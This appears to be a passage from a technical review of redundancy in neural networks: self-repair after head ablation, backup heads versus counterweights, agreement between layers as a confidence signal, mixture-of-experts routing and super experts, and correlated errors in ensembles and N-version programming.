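Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text instead of selected facts, and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head across a million tokens of the model's training data. They found some self-repair for many heads in the later layers, in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

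One cause, unrelated to backups, is normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes that number smaller, so every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing the head makes normalisation scale everything else up by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this scaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it adds no evidence for any token and cannot change which one scores highest.

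Another cause of apparent repair is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference looks like repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens tested.

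Rushing and Nanda also suggest why real backups might exist. Each layer may refine the draft answer in the running total, so that a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. When they gave the backup name movers the vector that the name movers read, the backups began to copy names too, so both groups probably respond to the same signal. The backups therefore protect the answer if a name mover fails, but not if the signal is wrong. If earlier heads had marked the wrong name as the repeated one, the name movers and their backups would probably copy the same wrong name.

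Ablation can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so some apparent repair may just be erratic behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing the removal of a block with a change of the same size, in the same place, that was unrelated to what the block had computed. The amount of compensation depended on the block's content and not simply on the size of the disturbance, so at least in that model, compensation is more than a general reaction to damage.

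### Counterweights that look like backups

Deleting a component tests only one level of damage, so it cannot show whether a second component is a backup that switches on when the first fails or one that always responds in proportion to the first one's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore reduced the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

The researchers asked four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept only the pairs the model judged correctly. They measured the verdict as the gap between the logits for "true" and "false".

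Despite the many other components, much of the verdict depended on a single neuron in Llama-3-8B and two neurons in each of the other models. When the researchers gave these neurons the values they had taken on the partner statement, the verdict lost 53% to 57% of its strength.

Next, the researchers varied the core's signal and measured the response of later parts of the network. They expressed the strength of the signal as a dose, λ, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 when the core has the value from the opposite statement. They studied single neurons and similar small units, which they call directions, and chose those whose weights raise or lower the scores of words connected with truth or falsity. Within the natural range of doses, from 1 to −1, the contribution of a direction to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

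contribution = own part + γ × λ

The slope, γ (gamma), measures how the direction responds to the core. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these, called relays, had a positive slope and passed the core's signal on. The other 52, called counterweights, had a negative slope. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of its variation depending on the model, whereas a component that switched on only in an emergency would have stayed flat and then risen.

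A counterweight can look like a backup. Suppose, for example, that the core adds 4 to the margin for the correct verdict and a counterweight always subtracts a quarter of the core's signal.

| Core's signal | Counterweight | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| +4 (normal) | −1 | +3 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0 |
| −4 (core is wrong) | +1 | −3 |

Ablating the core removes the 4 it supplied, but the margin falls by only 3 because the counterweight stops subtracting 1. This can be mistaken for a backup supplying 1. If the core is wrong, the counterweight makes the model a little less confident in the wrong verdict, but it cannot reverse the verdict because it has no information beyond the signal it opposes.

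Real counterweights are more complicated. The "own part" of the formula differs between true and false statements, so many of these directions receive some information by routes that bypass the core. At large enough doses, some of them also switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9, though some of those doses were beyond the natural range. The information from those other routes could be independent evidence, or it could come from the same source.

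Counting the components for and against a verdict would be misleading both before and after ablation. A counterweight that opposes the verdict would be counted against it in the intact model and for it after ablation, but in both cases much of the counterweight's contribution is a fixed multiple of the core's.

The slopes also appear to be a lasting property of the network. They were steeper where a direction's input weights lined up more closely with the core's output (a rank correlation of 0.73), and the counterweights responded similarly in versions of the models without instruction training. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. But the study covers only one task and one output token, and the ratio of 52 to 16 may reflect the choice of directions related to words for truth and falsity.

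### Backups that restore the answer

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backup heads and test whether they maintain the behaviour. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. Ablating heads only in the intact model may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because removing either changes nothing.

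When researchers removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small, the model's margin between the correct and incorrect names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the removal but froze the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response to the removal helped to maintain the answer.

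The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To check that the method was not just detecting a general reaction to damage, the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss caused similar harm. The figure then fell to 40%, which is below chance. Holding normalisation constant raised the score for finding the real backups to 98%.

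Evidence from other settings is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In eleven of twelve tests on different mechanisms, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair, though the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a partial circuit better than random heads did, but in three of those models, heads chosen only because they did the same kind of work did at least as well.

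This result and the finding that backups are counterweights can both be true of the same head, although they seem to conflict. The two studies mostly address different questions. Gong and colleagues ask whether a head's response keeps the answer in place, while Ahmad and colleagues ask whether that response follows a rule already operating in the intact model. Freezing a counterweight at its original value would also lower the margin, because the head would keep opposing a signal that was no longer there.

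Some details of the backup experiment fit a standing slope. The backups' response grew steadily as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. The backups were also contributing 0.57 before any removal, so as a group they were not fully dormant. Ahmad and colleagues tested heads in this circuit as well. Of the ten that their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may respond in some other way, so whether true emergency backups exist is still disputed.

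Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response in the same models. After they removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that now suppressed the answer less, and 0.51 came from increases elsewhere in the network. Normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 is a net total for all other components, so it may include reduced suppression by components that the researchers had not identified as suppressors.

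They also compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows the effect of removing the same amount of direct support for the correct name from the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Support removed (logits) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Made up by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the final margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |
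| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model repaired the damage completely and slightly overshot, while the large one lost about three quarters of the removed support. The large model had much less existing suppression to release, and the increases elsewhere were also smaller. A second model family, OPT, showed the same trend. This evidence comes from one task, but it suggests that the resilience found in small models may not exist in large ones. Nearly all self-repair experiments have used models that are small by current standards.

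Where the backups get their information matters more for the reliability of a model's judgment than which account of backups is right. Name movers and backup name movers receive information from the same sentence after the same earlier heads have processed it. None of these experiments tests whether the backups would produce the correct name on prompts where the name movers produce the wrong one.

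### Agreement between layers

Other researchers leave the network intact and use agreement among its layers as a sign of confidence. The logit lens applies the model's final readout to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. This gives roughly the output the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, measured how many of these provisional answers match the final one:

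internal consistency = number of earlier layers that match the final answer / number of earlier layers

In tests of Llama-2 and Mistral models on true-or-false questions, chains of reasoning that led to wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency than those that led to correct answers. In one logic puzzle about an invented creature, a correct chain scored 0.875 and an incorrect one 0.656.

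The researchers then sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and weighted each one's vote by its internal consistency. Averaged over four sets of questions, this beat an ordinary majority vote by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt style. When they used questions with known answers to learn a weight for each layer, the gain rose to between 1.3 and 3.6 points, so agreement in some layers was evidently more useful than in others.

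The study also found a layer whose agreement gave no information about whether an answer was correct. On one set of logic questions, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% regardless of the question. Without correction, it would have agreed with every "True" answer and disagreed with every "False" one. Xie and colleagues adjusted each layer so that it gave the two answers equally often. This works when half of the answers are true, as they were in this test, but a user who doesn't know the right proportion couldn't make the same correction with confidence.

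Even unbiased layers provide little independent confirmation of one another's answers, because each layer's provisional answer comes from a running total that includes everything the earlier layers added. If layer 10 gives a wrong answer a large lead and later layers add little, every later layer will produce the same answer, although only one layer supplied the evidence. Low agreement can still be informative, because it means that later layers overturned an earlier provisional answer, which probably happens more often on hard questions.

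Later work confirms that intermediate layers carry a signal about correctness, but a less informative one than many independent layers would provide. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) describes the layers as a "weak-to-strong" ensemble and finds that confidence at intermediate layers helps predict whether an answer is correct. But the difference between right and wrong answers is clearest at the final layer, so the main benefit of the earlier layers may be that the signal appears sooner.

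Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, looked at neurons instead of layers. They sampled 64 answers to each question, recorded which neurons were active for each, and chose the answer whose neurons overlapped most with those of its closest neighbours. On competition mathematics, this method was right 85.0% of the time with one model and 78.3% with another, compared with 86.7% and 78.3% for a majority vote on the answers. Samples that reach the same answer by similar reasoning probably use similar neurons, so the overlap may largely repeat what a vote already shows. Unlike a majority vote, the method can pick a promising sample after only 32 tokens and can be used on computer code, where there is no single answer to vote on, although its results on code were mixed.

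Agreement between layers fails on confident errors, where a user would most need it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, right and wrong ones developed in almost the same way in Mistral-7B. Both settled only in about the last 15% of the layers, and their paths through the earlier layers overlapped, so those layers gave no sign of which answers were wrong.

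Resampling the answer did not help much either. The instruction-trained models repeated the same invented answer for 68% of their confident errors. A standard measure of disagreement between samples ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time in base models but only 51% in instruction-trained ones, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The network may still contain information about these errors when its components agree. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied numerical questions about finance and found that 5% to 19% of all answers, depending on the model family, were wrong even though every sample agreed. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, on answers already marked right or wrong. Among the unanimous answers, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% to 77% of the time, while signals from the models' outputs were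 close to chance. The probe learned from outside information, the marked answers, that agreement between layers does not provide. Its advantage disappeared on a different task, so each new task would require new marked answers.

### Whether joint training discounts overlapping parts

One possible reply to the worry about shared evidence is that training adjusts a network's components together. Training to predict text heavily penalises confident mistakes, so it should shrink the contributions of components that always use the same evidence. On this view, counting agreeing components would mislead an outside observer, but the model's own probability would already be corrected for the overlap.

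There is good evidence that training at least partly corrects for duplicated evidence. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the base models' confidence differed from their accuracy by only 2 to 10 percentage points on average. Without this correction, the gap would probably have been much larger.

Counterweights may develop during training to correct excessive support for an answer. In the smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value partway through the network, then falls as later components suppress it. Gupta and colleagues followed four of these models through training and found that suppression broadly tracked the size of this overshoot. This correlation fits the explanation, but the researchers did not alter either the overshoot or the suppression to see whether the other would change.

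The correction is fixed once training ends, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two components usually rely on separate clues, each favouring the same answer by 4 to 1. The model learns to count both in full, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. On an unfamiliar input, both components might rely on the same clue. The model's confidence would still be 94%, although the evidence would support only 80%.

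It is less clear whether this happens in practice. After instruction training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the five models grew to between 26 and 40 percentage points, and errors made with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. In one set of questions, these errors peaked for relatively obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between ten and ten thousand views a month. This seems to fit the argument, but the base models gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar subjects, so unfamiliarity alone did not defeat the correction.

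The change in training goal seems to have mattered more. Preference training rewards a model for widening the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, even when the model has little basis for either. When Huang and colleagues limited how far training could widen that gap, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method. Joint training therefore corrects for overlap only to the extent that its goal rewards accurate probabilities. Most people use models that were trained further with other goals.

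*DECK* (2026) provides better evidence about unfamiliar inputs. It trained probes to recognise correct answers at four depths of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On new questions from the same collection, the probes scored between 0.70 and 0.74 at every depth, where 0.5 is chance. On a different collection, only the probe at layer 8 remained reliably above chance, and only slightly. The other three failed together, although someone who saw all four agree on the familiar questions might have taken them for four separate checks. This shows that the link between a network's internal state and its accuracy can break on new material, but not that overlapping components caused the break.

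Ahmad and colleagues used only statements the models judged correctly. A more direct test would repeat the dose experiments on unfamiliar statements and on statements the model gets wrong, to see whether the counterweights keep the same slopes and whether those slopes still suit the evidence.

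## Experiments on routing in mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, the router excludes most of a layer's experts before they compute anything, so the layer's reliability depends on both the router and the experts.

### One token through a router

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, write the weights and combined output of the k highest-scoring experts as follows (leaving out some optional random noise):

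g_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over the chosen experts)

output = sum of g_i × E_i(x) over the chosen experts

Here x is the token's vector, s_i is the score of expert i, g_i is its weight, and E_i(x) is its output.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them. The correct next token is "Canberra", and the table shows how much each expert's output would raise the logit of "Canberra" relative to that of "Sydney".

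| Expert | Router score | Weight | Effect on the lead | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | +1 | +0.73 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | −4 | −1.08 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | +3 | not run |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | +2 | not run |

The layer lowers the lead by 0.34, which moves the model toward the wrong city, although three of the four experts would have moved it toward the right one. The layer also doesn't compare the two experts it runs. A has almost three times B's weight, but B's output is four times as large, so B's contribution outweighs A's. If C's score had been 1.1 instead of 0.9, the router would have run C instead of B, and the layer would have raised the lead by 1.58. A small change in a token's vector can therefore reverse a layer's contribution.

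Routing is closer to delegation than to a vote. In a real model, nobody would know the effects of C and D, because the model never computes them. Training has the same limitation, which Yoon and colleagues call a "counterfactual blind spot". It refines the scores and weights of the chosen experts without using the outputs of the others, so it provides no evidence of whether one of them would have done better. Routing also changes little after the early stages of training, so a poor early choice can persist.

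### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether questions about different subjects, such as law and chemistry, go to different experts. They used three models (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B) and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and listed the k experts with the highest averages.

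They compared these lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts score 0.78 if they share seven and 1 if they share all eight. Two random lists of eight drawn from 64 experts would typically share one and score about 0.07.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use the term "standing committee" for the small group of experts that ranks consistently high in nearly every domain. The committees had one to five members per layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the total weight. Other committees received less, and in OLMoE their share ranged from 14.5% to 44%.

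The study also reports average Gini coefficients of 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when a single expert receives all of it. These figures add little to the overlap result, because if the same k of E experts always shared the weight evenly, the coefficient would already be 1 − k/E, which is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models. Qwen's value is highest mainly because it runs the smallest fraction of its experts, 8 out of 128.

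The overlap may partly reflect the method. By default, the researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts on different subjects often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and a router could weight the experts similarly when the words are identical.

Averages over a domain can also hide differences between tokens. In the study's examples, words such as "the" and "which" went repeatedly to committee members across several domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. So a model can specialise by type of word without specialising by exam subject.

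Committees also change with the kind of text. The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees, but most of the members were not on the exam committees. Across the 14 layers they report, only eight of the 28 web-page committee members are also on the same layer's exam committee, though this is still well above the one or so expected by chance.

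Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its expert committees by blocking them one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked the committee in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in the last layer. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. With the last layer's committee blocked, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of the answers counted as wrong were therefore probably garbled text, and the test may show more about the model's ability to produce an answer than about its judgment. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare these results with blocking other experts at random.

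None of this shows that the domains share errors. An expert computes a different output for each input, so an expert used for both law and chemistry can contribute to correct answers in one domain and wrong answers in the other. Evidence of shared errors would be a set of questions from several domains that the model gets wrong because of the same expert.

### Three experts out of 6,144

Routing weight is also a poor measure of how much a model depends on an expert. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) identified a few "super experts" whose outputs contain extremely large values. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest output values of three experts were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeded 64.

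The researchers then made each model skip these experts whenever the router picked them. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers.

| Model and type of test | Experts removed | Intact model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general tests | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general tests | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
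| Mixtral-8x7B, general tests | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning tests | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning tests | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on easy science questions fell only from 80% to 76%, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 90% to 42%. When it wrote out its reasoning on harder mathematics, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit in nearly every test. The damage may have been worst on reasoning tests because a fault that affects every token has more chances to disrupt a long answer than a short one.

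The super experts matter because they write huge values into the first token's part of the residual stream. The router gives them exceptionally high scores for that token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in each of three successive early layers amplifies these values. Attention heads in later layers then direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and a common explanation is that when no other token is relevant, the head's attention goes to the sink, where it does little harm. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90%.

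None of Qwen's three super experts appears on the committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues list for the model's first four layers. This is not surprising, because the researchers recorded weights at the last token, while the super experts have their main effect at the first token. So an expert can receive little weight on average and still be indispensable.

Someone who removed 100 of the model's 6,144 experts at random would miss all three super experts about 95% of the time, and could easily conclude that the model has plenty of spare capacity. That would be true of most experts but not of these three. Other parts of a network can partly make up for the loss of some attention heads, but the super experts have no effective backup.

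The later experts and attention heads all depend on the same attention sinks, so they malfunction together when the sinks disappear, even though they are intact themselves. Comparing their outputs would not reveal this dependence in advance. Testing the model on more subjects would not reveal it either, because the same super experts appeared whether the text was code, mathematics or Chinese exam questions.

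### When delegation pays

Ignoring most experts can help, because an expert with nothing useful to add may still add noise. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares specialists chosen by a router with a "dense" model that has the same total number of parameters and uses all of them on every input.

For example, suppose there are four equally common tasks, each with its own input feature. The correct output equals the current task's feature, which has a variance of 4, and the other three features are zero. Random noise with a variance of 1 is then added to all four features.

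- A dense linear model must treat every input alike. Its best policy is to add up half of each feature, which loses half of the signal and lets in noise from all four features. Its mean squared error is 2.
- A specialist reads only its own feature and multiplies it by 0.8. Its mean squared error is 0.8.
- A specialist that receives another task's input reads only noise and misses the signal entirely. Its mean squared error is 4.64.

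Routing is therefore better than the dense model if the router sends fewer than about 31% of inputs to the wrong specialist, and worse if it sends more. Sun and colleagues prove a general result that correct routing outperforms the dense model. They also find that the dense model can do better when an input contains a strong signal from another task that attracts the router.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reaches a compatible result for routers that pick one expert. If straight boundaries separate the kinds of input and each kind has a strong expert, the system can perform as well as one that always picks the right expert, apart from the error added by having to learn the routing rule.

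The experiments by Sun and colleagues mostly support the theory. On artificial data, specialists with a perfect router were right 70.3% of the time and a dense model 60.6%, and the gap stayed above nine points even when the tasks' features overlapped heavily. On clean photographs, a sparse image model and a dense one were almost equally accurate (84.8% and 84.3%), but under heavy noise the sparse model scored 59.7% and the dense one 46.6%. The sparse model also received higher-resolution images, which could explain part of its lead. On three of four text datasets, noise harmed the routed classifiers less than the dense ones, but on the fourth, a collection of news articles, it harmed them more.

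Teng and colleagues measured the effect of misrouting in a language model by sending each token to experts in the middle of the router's ranking instead of the highest-ranked ones. The model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the actual next token, rose from 3.19 to 7.25, roughly equivalent to that probability falling from 1 in 24 to 1 in 1,400. If experts were interchangeable voters, this change should have done far less damage.

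The researchers then trained a model with extra emphasis on the experts that had the highest losses. Normal performance hardly changed, and forced misrouting raised the loss to 7.07 instead of 7.25, a 4.3% smaller increase. The experts became slightly better substitutes for one another, but the model still failed badly without its usual ones. The test is much harsher than ordinary routing errors because it misroutes every token.

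### Different routes, similar outputs

Other evidence suggests that routes are partly interchangeable. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised models. Merging changed between 27% and 54% of the expert selections. Some developers treat such changes as damage that needs repair.

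The researchers ran the same input through the merged model's experts twice, once using the merged model's own route and once using the specialised model's. They compared the two outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The outputs were very similar, averaging between 0.90 and 0.98 in six settings. But the swapped experts were not similar to their replacements. Even the closest pair in each swap had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10.

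Much of the similarity probably comes from experts that both routes use. If each route uses eight equally weighted experts, and all the experts' outputs are equally long and at right angles to one another, two routes that share six experts have a similarity of 0.75. Wang, Gu and colleagues controlled for this by testing random routes with the same overlap and the same weights. The random routes scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower than the real ones, so the routers' choices preserve the output better than chance. However, the random routes still scored at least about 0.75.

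This is consistent with the forced-misrouting test. Both routes here came from trained routers and usually shared experts, while Teng and colleagues replaced the chosen experts with ones the router ranked much lower. There seems to be redundancy among routes close to the chosen one, but little among those further away.

Scrambling the routers' scores in OLMoE gave results consistent with this. The model could evidently tolerate bad routing in one of its 16 layers, but not in several. With one layer scrambled, restoring the correct routes brought no consistent benefit. With four scrambled, restoring them recovered 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points of accuracy on science questions, and with all 16 scrambled, 26.6 to 32.8 points.

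By contrast, restoring the specialised models' routes in merged models brought no reliable gain. How much two routes differed also predicted no better than chance whether restoring the old one would help. A change of experts is therefore weak evidence that a model has made a mistake. Agreement between routes is equally weak evidence that the model is right, because two routes with similar outputs will usually lead to the same answer, correct or not.

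### Several routers instead of one

A single router makes each layer's routing decisions, so combining several routers might correct its mistakes. Veselý and Jitaru (2026) tested this in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* by averaging the weights that up to 32 routers gave to between 2 and 32 small experts. They trained the routers and experts together on two image-classification and two numerical-prediction tasks, with five random starts for each configuration.

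On three of the four tasks, adding routers lowered the error measure by up to about 10%, with little gain beyond 16 routers. On the fourth, recognising house numbers in photographs, one router did about 20% better than fixed equal weights, but adding more routers did not consistently improve the results.

A standard identity explains why averaging can help. For squared error,

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average

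Suppose the correct value is 10, and two routers' weights lead to predictions of 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean prediction is 11, and each prediction is 3 away from it, so the squared error of the mean is 10 − 3² = 1. If both predictions had been 14, averaging them would have left the squared error at 16. For a given average error, averaging helps only to the extent that the predictions differ.

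As the researchers added routers, the routers disagreed more, while their individual errors stayed about the same. The experts also became more diverse but individually less accurate, which cancelled part of the gain. Rewarding the routers directly for disagreeing had no consistent benefit, because it raised each router's own error by about as much as the disagreement reduced their combined error.

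These networks were tiny, and every expert contributed to every output. The results may not carry over to large language models, where a router excludes most experts. Veselý and Jitaru conclude that the gains probably do not justify training so many extra routers.

### How often experts err together

No study appears to have measured ρ, the error correlation, between the experts of a language model. Like an attention head, an expert produces no answer of its own that researchers could mark as right or wrong.

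The closest available measure of agreement among experts is the similarity of their outputs. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, ran all 32 experts in each layer on the same tokens and averaged the cosine similarity over every pair. The average was about 0.025 with the usual training penalty for uneven use of experts. A new penalty, which encourages the router to send similar tokens to the same experts, reduced it to between 0.003 and 0.004 and also improved the model's predictions.

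Such low averages suggest little duplication, but some experts could still be duplicates. Thirty-two experts form 496 pairs, so if 12 pairs were exact duplicates and the rest were unrelated, the average would be 0.024.

Dissimilar outputs can also cause the same error. For example, the output vectors (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but if the first number is the effect on the correct answer's score, both lower that score by 1. To estimate ρ, researchers would need to know how each expert affects the answer, not just whether its output resembles the others'.

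*Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) trains a router to estimate the size of the error on each token. On new data, tokens with higher predicted errors tended to have higher actual errors. But the paper cautions that the scores for individual experts are not observations of what would have happened if the model had used those experts.

Researchers also can't safely infer the quality of individual experts from the accuracy of the whole model. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, study a simplified mixture in which an observer sees only the combined predictions and tries to recover each expert. If experts that run together make similar predictions, changes in one can partly cancel changes in another, so a fitted model can predict well while getting the individual experts wrong. The problem grows quickly with the number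 of active experts. Halving the difference between the two most similar experts multiplies the researchers' upper bound on the recovery error by 4 when two experts are active, and by 16,384 when eight are. Because these are upper bounds, the actual error may be smaller.

Anyone with access to a model's weights could force one expert at a time into the computation, including on tokens for which the router would not have picked it, and record whether the final answer is still right. Comparing these records would show which experts cause errors on the same questions. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, testing each of the 6,144 experts on 1,000 questions would take more than six million runs.

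## Experiments with separately built or varied models

Researchers can mark each separately built model's answers right or wrong, so they can directly measure how often the models err together and how much combining them improves accuracy.

### What averaging removes

The identity that explains why averaging several routers can help comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let y be the correct value for some input, f_i the output of network i, and f̄ the average of the outputs, using weights that sum to one. Each network's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's own error:

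f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides produces two squares and a cross term, 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − y). Averaged over the networks, the cross term vanishes, because the distances from an average always cancel out. This leaves

squared error of the ensemble = average squared error of the members − average of (f_i − f̄)²

Krogh and Vedelsby showed that the squared error of an ensemble of networks equals its members' average squared error minus a term they call the ambiguity, which measures how much the networks disagree and can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore means that the members' errors are large on average, but weak disagreement doesn't mean that they are small, because the outputs may be close together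 and far from the truth.

Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples. They trained five small networks on a simple square wave, and at each step they added the input, out of 800 random ones, on which the networks disagreed most. The resulting ensemble had a lower error than one trained on randomly chosen inputs.

How much would more members help? Suppose each member's error has average b and variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. (Here ρ concerns the size of numerical errors, not whether answers are right or wrong.) Adding up variances and covariances, as for correlated votes, gives the variance of the average of M members:

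ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.4 and M = 10, the variance is 0.4σ² + 0.06σ² = 0.46σ², and adding more members cannot reduce it below 0.4σ². The formula does not include the shared bias b, which adds b² to the expected squared error regardless of the number of members. The table uses σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4.

| | One model | Ten models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
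| Expected squared error, no shared bias | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Expected squared error, shared bias of 2 | 5.00 | 4.46 | 4.40 |
| Expected disagreement in either case | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Averaging ten models removes more than half of the error in the first row and about a tenth in the second. Someone who saw only the outputs would measure the same disagreement in both cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

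In the 1980s, software engineers ran a controlled test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts help because they tend to wear out independently. It is not obvious that design faults in software are also independent, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out. Some engineers had proposed testing two versions against each other without a list of correct outputs, and treating any output that both versions produced as correct.

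Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment in which students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

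Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight failed together on two inputs.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all 323 of them. The California program failed on only 936 of a million inputs, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

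About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Several overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification.

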